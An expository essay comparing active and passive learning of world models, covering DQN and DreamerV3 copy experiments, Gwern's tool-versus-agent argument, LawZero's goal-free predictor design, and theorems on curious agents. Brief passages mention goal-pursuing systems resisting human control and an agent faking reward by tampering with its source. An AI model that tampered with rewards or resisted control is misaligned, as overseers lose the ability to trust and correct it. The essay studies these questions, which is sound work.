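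Very young children may not benefit from choosing. In *Word learning from a tablet app* (2020), 30-month-olds in Germany and Malaysia recognised new words more accurately when the app chose for them. *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants' Novel Word Learning* (2025) reports a similar comparison, which did not show the advantage for choosers that the researchers had expected.

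### A passive copy of a game-playing agent

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) built a machine version of the carousel. They used a form of DQN, a program that plays Atari games by estimating the value of each possible action with a neural network and usually taking the one with the highest estimate. An active agent played and learned from its experience. A passive agent with different random starting weights trained on the same batches of data in the same order, including the actions and rewards, and played only in tests.

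Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did far worse. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but on average their highest-valued actions differed in more than three quarters of the states.

Suppose the best action in some state is worth 10 points and two others are worth 5 each. The active network overestimates one of the worse actions at 12, so the agent takes it, gets 5 and corrects the estimate. The passive network also estimates 12, but for the other worse action. The active agent rarely takes that action, so the data both networks learn from contain little to correct the error, and when the passive agent finally plays, it chooses that action every time.

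Ostrovski and colleagues investigated why such errors are so damaging. In DQN, the target value for an action includes the network's own estimate of the value of what comes next, so an error in one state can spread to others. They therefore gave the passive network targets that the active network had computed. This stopped the passive network from overestimating values more than the active one did, but the passive agent still played badly in all but the easiest games. The spread of errors seems to make the problem worse but not to be its main cause.

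Broader data helped more. The passive agent came closer to the active agent's score when the active agent took more random actions. A larger store of past games slowed the passive agent's decline but didn't prevent it. Training longer on the same data made the decline worse.

How the network generalises also contributed. A network assigns values even to actions it has hardly seen, and training on common actions can shift those values. When the passive agent used the active agent's network and trained only the last layer, it played about as well as the active agent.

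In another version, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a partly trained active agent. The researchers then froze the original and trained the copy on data from the original's further play. Although this data came from the copy's own initial policy, the copy quickly got much worse in all but the easiest games. Different starting beliefs can't explain this. Training on the policy's usual actions had distorted the estimates for its unusual ones. An agent that was still playing would have acted on a distorted estimate, seen the result and corrected it.

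The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. Training the passive network to reproduce the active network's estimates also closed much of the gap, and in some games all of it. These estimates cover every action, including those the active agent rarely took, so the passive network is less likely to make errors.

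DQN was designed to learn while playing. Methods designed for recorded data often keep the policy close to actions that are common in the data, or deliberately underestimate the value of other actions. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that, without strong safeguards of this kind, deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data.

### Copies with a world model

DQN has no world model, so these results don't show whether learning one from recordings causes the same problem. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* with DreamerV3, which trains its policy entirely on its world model's predictions. They used 31 simulated tasks, such as walking, handling objects and playing simple games. They trained a tandem agent, which received the active agent's batches in the original order, and a passive agent, which could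 use the active agent's complete record from the start.

Both copies often did worse than the active agent, especially the tandem one. The passive agent sometimes learned faster at first, because it had successful runs to learn from at the beginning. In a maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The median place on its route appeared 650 times in the record, compared with 55 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. Once a copy strayed into unfamiliar places, its model made errors, which led to actions that took it further off course. At one point, the passive agent was steering a ball that its model showed near the goal when the ball was actually far away.

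The copies' models also had higher prediction errors, but Chen and colleagues measured each model along its own agent's route. The copies went to places that the record barely covered, where the active agent's model might have done just as badly. The results therefore show that the active agent's model matched its policy better, but not that it was a better world model over all states and actions.

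To separate the two, Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agent the active agent's world model at every training step and let it learn only its own policy. The tandem agent's performance loss became very small in a hopping task but remained large in a task with a four-legged robot. An active agent corrects its model along its own route, so the model can still contain errors that a different policy will exploit.

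The copies' difficulties don't contradict the Bayesian argument. A tandem agent with exactly the same weights and batches as the active agent would be the same agent. Chen and colleagues found that even a small difference in starting weights eventually led to a large difference in performance, although they ran this test only once for each setting.

### Repairing the loss

Chen and colleagues trained one passive agent on the second half of the active agent's record, which consisted mostly of skilled runs, and another on an equally large random sample of the whole record. The agent trained on the second half generally did worse, as one would expect from the theorems on coverage.

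Exploration data helped in most tasks. The researchers had an active agent collect data using only a curiosity reward, Plan2Explore's disagreement signal, and trained passive agents on that data. In some tasks, the passive agents matched an agent that had learned by pursuing the task. They did much worse in two hard tasks, running on four legs and picking up and placing an object, because much of the data had little to do with the task. Collecting data with a mixture of curiosity and task rewards worked better in those two, but the best mixture differed between tasks.

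The other remedy was to let the passive agent collect some data of its own. When it collected 2,000 steps for every 20,000 steps of training, or 10% extra data, it generally performed as well as the active agent. With 1% extra data, training became unstable in some tasks.

Chen and colleagues also tried an adaptive schedule, in which the agent collected data only when its model's error on its own test runs was more than 1.35 times the error on recorded runs. This worked about as well and added between 0 and 20% to the data, with an average of 5.7%. That figure excludes the test runs. The agent made four every 5,000 steps, or 800 over a million steps of training. At 500 steps per run, as in the maze, that is 400,000 steps, far more than the agent added to its data. The fixed 10% schedule doesn't need test runs, so it may need less interaction with the environment in practice.

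### What the copy lacks

In the machine experiments, the passive copy lacks both information and the chance to correct its own errors, and the two are closely connected. The active agent acted on its mistakes, which produced the evidence that corrected them. Its record contains that evidence but may not contain what another network would need to correct its own mistakes. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when text classifiers trained on examples that a different classifier had selected.

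A curator is in a similar position to the teacher who needed three examples for a known max-margin classifier but all 500 for an unknown learner. If the curator can see where a particular learner goes wrong, a small amount of data from those situations may be enough. The learner's own test runs are a convenient way to find them, but a person could also record the missing situations. Data meant for any learner must cover the mistakes that any learner might make, which requires much broader exploration.

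An active learner also needs that breadth if its world model has to be accurate in every state. An agent that corrects its own mistakes gets a model that is reliable in the states its policy visits, and the agent in the maze had little reason to leave its route once it had found the goal.

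## Whether data gathering needs an agent

A world model that has to be accurate everywhere needs data from places that no expert would visit. Researchers disagree about whether the AI system that learns the model should collect this data itself.

### Learning by acting

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares agents with "tool AIs", which only answer questions and leave people to act. Others had proposed tool AIs as the safer design. Gwern expects them to fall behind, partly because customers want things done for them and partly because tools will be less intelligent. In this view, the skills needed to choose a good action are also used to choose which example to train on, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. Data from routine human use have large gaps because people avoid the worst mistakes. Random data also have gaps. For example, a robot arm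 moving at random almost never grips anything, while an agent can repeat its best attempt and vary it.

Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to do nothing except answer questions, and can do better whenever acting helps. This applies the containment argument from the first section to whole systems, and it too holds only under certain conditions. Gwern says the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless, and enough time for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. Mistakes must also be reversible, because an agent that gets permanently stuck can no longer match a tool that didn't.

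The proof also compares an agent with a tool that gets no help, but in practice a tool can train on data that people or other agents collected. Gwern's argument gives a good reason for somebody to explore, but the system that learns the world model need not be the one that explored.

Some of Gwern's examples, such as attention, don't involve gathering data. Attention lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Language models that only predict text use it too, so tools already have this advantage. Gwern also accepts that making everything a decision can require more data, because the system has to learn to make the extra decisions.

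Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. They say a fixed procedure for generating artificial data won't help for long, because the learner outgrows it. The learner therefore has to produce its own data by acting, which gives it harder material as it improves. Without such contact with the world, they write, it becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". For example, a system trained on the beliefs of 1,000 years ago might explain physical events in religious terms. People got past those beliefs by running experiments.

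Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is strong evidence that learning from experience can outdo learning from human records when checking is automatic and mistakes do no harm. It is weaker evidence about world models, because a proof checker's rules are known exactly. AlphaProof had no transition function to discover and only had to learn which steps were worth taking. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents mastered simulated games but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect agents to handle such problems once they act over months or years and learn from measured results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks.

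### Learning by predicting

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he disagrees with Gwern about where their intelligence comes from. He estimated that 99.9% of GPT-3.5's training computation was spent on predicting fixed text, with a light adaptation afterwards to turn the predictor into a chatbot. He expects very large static models to keep supplying most of the intelligence, whatever is built on top of them.

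That share of computation has probably fallen since. According to the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, developers now have a model attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times and train it on the attempts that succeed. This works only if the model already has some chance of success, so developers also pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples. Barak seems right that experience builds on prediction, but a share of computation doesn't show who gathered the data, and the text these models predict is largely a record of what people found out by acting.

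LawZero, a non-profit organisation led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a predictor with no goals, because a capable system that pursues goals may resist human control. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: the actions available to a system, its preferences about what happens, and its intelligence. LawZero wants to limit the first two and increase the third. The predictor learns from statements labelled by source. For example, given "Newton said he had an apple", it takes as fact only that Newton said this, and infers whether he had one.

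*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that training depend only on a fixed data set and the starting beliefs, and that the consequences of the predictor's answers never feed back into the same training run. The paper bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. The bound is reassuring only if both are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove in general.

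Such a predictor doesn't seek out data. Suppose it has only the hourly log of the pump and the valve, and assigns equal probability to the pump controlling the valve and the valve controlling the pump. If somebody asks how often the valve will be open after a person forces the pump on, it averages the two answers, 80% and 50%, and gives 65%. Fornasiere and colleagues say that their system would leave such a tie unresolved rather than look for an experiment to break it. About 25 forced trials would break the tie, but someone else would have to decide to run them.

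### How much agency each gain needs

Choosing data from a pool needs hardly any agency. A program can score each unlabelled picture or web page and sort the list by score. It changes nothing outside the computer and needs no goal that lasts beyond the sorting.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system without goals could choose experiments. The system keeps a probability for each theory and estimates the expected information gain of each possible experiment. In the pump and valve example, watching for another hour has an expected gain of zero, while forcing the pump on once has an expected gain of 0.07 bits. The system proposes forcing the pump on, and people carry out the experiment and add the result to the data.

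There are usually too many possible experiments to score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a second network to propose them. The system picks a candidate experiment, then a theory in proportion to its probability, and then a result that this theory predicts. It estimates how informative the experiment would be from how much better this theory predicts the result than the average theory does. After many imagined trials, the network learns to propose informative experiments more often. A guardrail, a separate check for likely harm, rejects the dangerous ones. This method could capture most of the benefit of intervening to find causes, because experiments to find causes often need only a short list of settings.

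Reaching distant states takes planning. Suppose a learner knows the first 14 right buttons of the combination lock and rates each press only by what it will learn from that press. It already knows what all four buttons do at each of the first 14 steps, so it will learn nothing from pressing any of them. If it breaks these ties at random, it will reach the fifteenth step about once in 268 million episodes. To get there reliably, it needs a plan that lasts through the episode, because it has to make 14 uninformative presses before it can make one that teaches it something.

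Open-ended exploration needs the most agency. A curious robot in an unfamiliar building, with no list of experiments and no target, has to decide what is worth finding out, pursue it for days and change its plan when something unexpected happens. Few of the gains measured so far needed this kind of exploration. In several experiments, the best data came from people playing freely or from planned variations on demonstrations. The theorems that capable agents contain world models don't show that learning a world model requires an agent of this kind.

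### Who plans the route through the lock?

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) assigns actions such as searching and using tools to separate, auditable code with a guardrail. This works well on the combination lock. A few lines of code can replay the known buttons, try a new one and record the result, which opens the lock within 61 episodes without using the predictor. Anyone can read the code and see that it will do nothing else.

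In a larger environment, the code can't just replay a list. It has to find which moves lead towards the unexplored part, and the obvious way is to query the predictor. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that you can turn an honest predictor into a policy by asking how likely each action is to achieve a goal. On the lock, that would take at most 80 queries per episode, four for each step. The code only compares the answers, so the predictor does the difficult part of the planning, although somebody else sets the goal.

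By LawZero's own account, the predictor and the code that directs it together form an agent. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the system would become an agent if its outputs and new observations were fed back into its next question. Long-range exploration therefore still involves agency, but the goals are in code that people can inspect and not in the predictor's training. That may well be safer. However, the safety theorem covers only the predictor, and the 2026 paper leaves the safety of agents built around it for later work.

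Keeping the two apart also takes time. Under the 2026 rules, new observations can be used to train the predictor only in a later run, with a larger data set. If the plan for the lock has to come from the trained predictor alone, each round of tests must wait for the next run. Each round could test many copies of the lock at once, trying every combination of the next few buttons. The table shows the tradeoff between the number of rounds and the number of episodes.

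| Steps tested per round | Rounds | Episodes per round | Episodes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 million | 2.1 million |
| 20 | 1 | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |

If each training run takes a month, testing one step at a time takes 20 months. Testing five at a time takes four months but needs about 50 times as many episodes. An agent that uses each result immediately avoids both the wait and the extra episodes. Four or five training runs may still be acceptable if episodes are easy to collect.

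### What can stand in for an agent

Human experimenters are the most obvious substitute for an agent, and how much they slow data gathering depends on the experiment. Gwern points out that if a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can at most double the speed. If a drug trial lasts three months and a person needs a day to approve it, the approval adds about 1% to the time. If a software test takes a second and the approval takes a minute, it takes 61 times as long as the test alone. Gwern also expects people who approve a machine's choices all day to lose the skill needed to check them.

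Users can gather data on a scale that no laboratory could match. A navigation app only suggests routes, but many drivers follow them, and their journeys show how traffic responds. Because the drivers act at the same time, collecting data from more of them takes no longer. But drivers go only where they have reason to go, and they may act on knowledge that the app doesn't record. A million users who press the lock's buttons at random are also not much better than one, unless they share what they find, which makes the crowd as a whole an adaptive learner.

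Self-driving cars show how much data this kind of collection can require. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. This is only weak evidence for the value of choosing which data to collect, because people and neural networks also differ in how they learn from the same data, and the essay attributes the gap to inefficient learning.

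In a simulator, an agent can explore quickly, restart at will and avoid breaking anything real. It can also discover new consequences of the rules it is given, as AlphaProof did with the rules of logic, but it can't discover a rule that the simulator's builder left out. For example, an agent can't learn the lock's combination from a simulated copy unless somebody has already found the combination and put it in the simulator.

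The record of past science has unusually good coverage for a fixed data set, because it includes the results of interventions that people chose based on earlier results. A predictor can also find things in it that the original researchers missed. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to start their system with all existing scientific theories and let it search for better ones. The system can measure how good any one theory is but can't be sure that no better one exists, which they compare to mapping a mountain range with only an altimeter. This search is a form of exploration, but it takes place entirely inside the computer, so it can't settle a question like that of the pump and the valve if no recorded experiment bears on it.

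In well-studied domains, these substitutes may together be enough. They are weakest where reaching informative states takes a long sequence of steps that nobody has tried, and where each step depends on the result of the last.

### Agents built to seek knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines an agent that has no reward and no teacher, and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Most reinforcement learners have to divide their time between exploring and using what they know, but for this agent the two are the same. In a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau pointed out another advantage of seeking knowledge. An agent may be able to fake a reward by tampering with its source, but it can't fake new knowledge, because it already knows anything it plants for itself to find.

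The 2011 agent worked only in deterministic worlds. In a random one, it might watch white noise forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) corrected this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* by having the agent maximise expected information gain. They proved that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, as a world model must. So in principle, pure exploration is enough to learn a world model. No computer can run the agent exactly, because it considers every computable world. Its results also depend on its starting beliefs, which determine how informative each observation is to it.

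Orseau and colleagues also proved that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because there is nothing more to learn inside. Suspected traps are harder. Suppose a door has a 10% chance of leading to the cellar with no stairs, and the agent can learn 20 bits elsewhere in the building. Finding out where the door leads is worth 0.47 bits. If the agent opens the door first, it can expect to learn 0.47 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.5 bits in total. If it opens the door last, it can expect 20.5 bits, so it will learn everything else first and then open the door.

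### The danger of exploring everything

Many theorems about exploration assume that every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption and studies asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected reward and the best it could still achieve from its current position shrinks to zero. This standard is lenient, because an agent trapped in a bad state meets it if no agent could do better from there.

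They also assumed that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. Under these assumptions, they proved that for any event, such as the agent's destruction, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses any real opportunity to bring it about. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer even destroy itself has lost most of its abilities.

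The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it pulls a certain lever 50 times and never again, although it keeps having the chance. A second world could be identical except that the 51st pull brings the maximum reward forever. Everything the agent sees fits both worlds, so it also stops at 50 pulls in the second one and never gets that reward. This contradicts the assumption that the agent is optimal in every environment. The same reasoning applies to any number of pulls and to every finite plan that a computer could carry out, so the agent must repeat every such plan without end.

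If one of those plans has at least a 0.001 probability of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 3,000 attempts is at most 5%, and this chance goes to zero as the attempts continue. The theorem covers Inq and BayesExp, two agents that pursue rewards but explore the same way as Orseau's. Cohen and colleagues proved a slightly weaker version of the theorem for a standard that requires optimality only on average over time.

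The result doesn't rule out safe exploration, because an agent doesn't have to be optimal in every possible world. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns ½. Another earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never starts earning 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second action is worth trying at the start, because trying it once has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and earns 0, the chance that it will ever earn 1 falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so a sensible agent stops. It may miss a permanent improvement that begins at step 150, and its world model will never include that improvement.

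Cohen and colleagues' own proposal, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a person. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. They proved that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that it asks for help less and less often. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and earlier agents that explored for themselves. Mentee decides when to gather data but leaves the choice of unfamiliar actions to the mentor, so it may never learn about parts of the environment that the mentor avoids.
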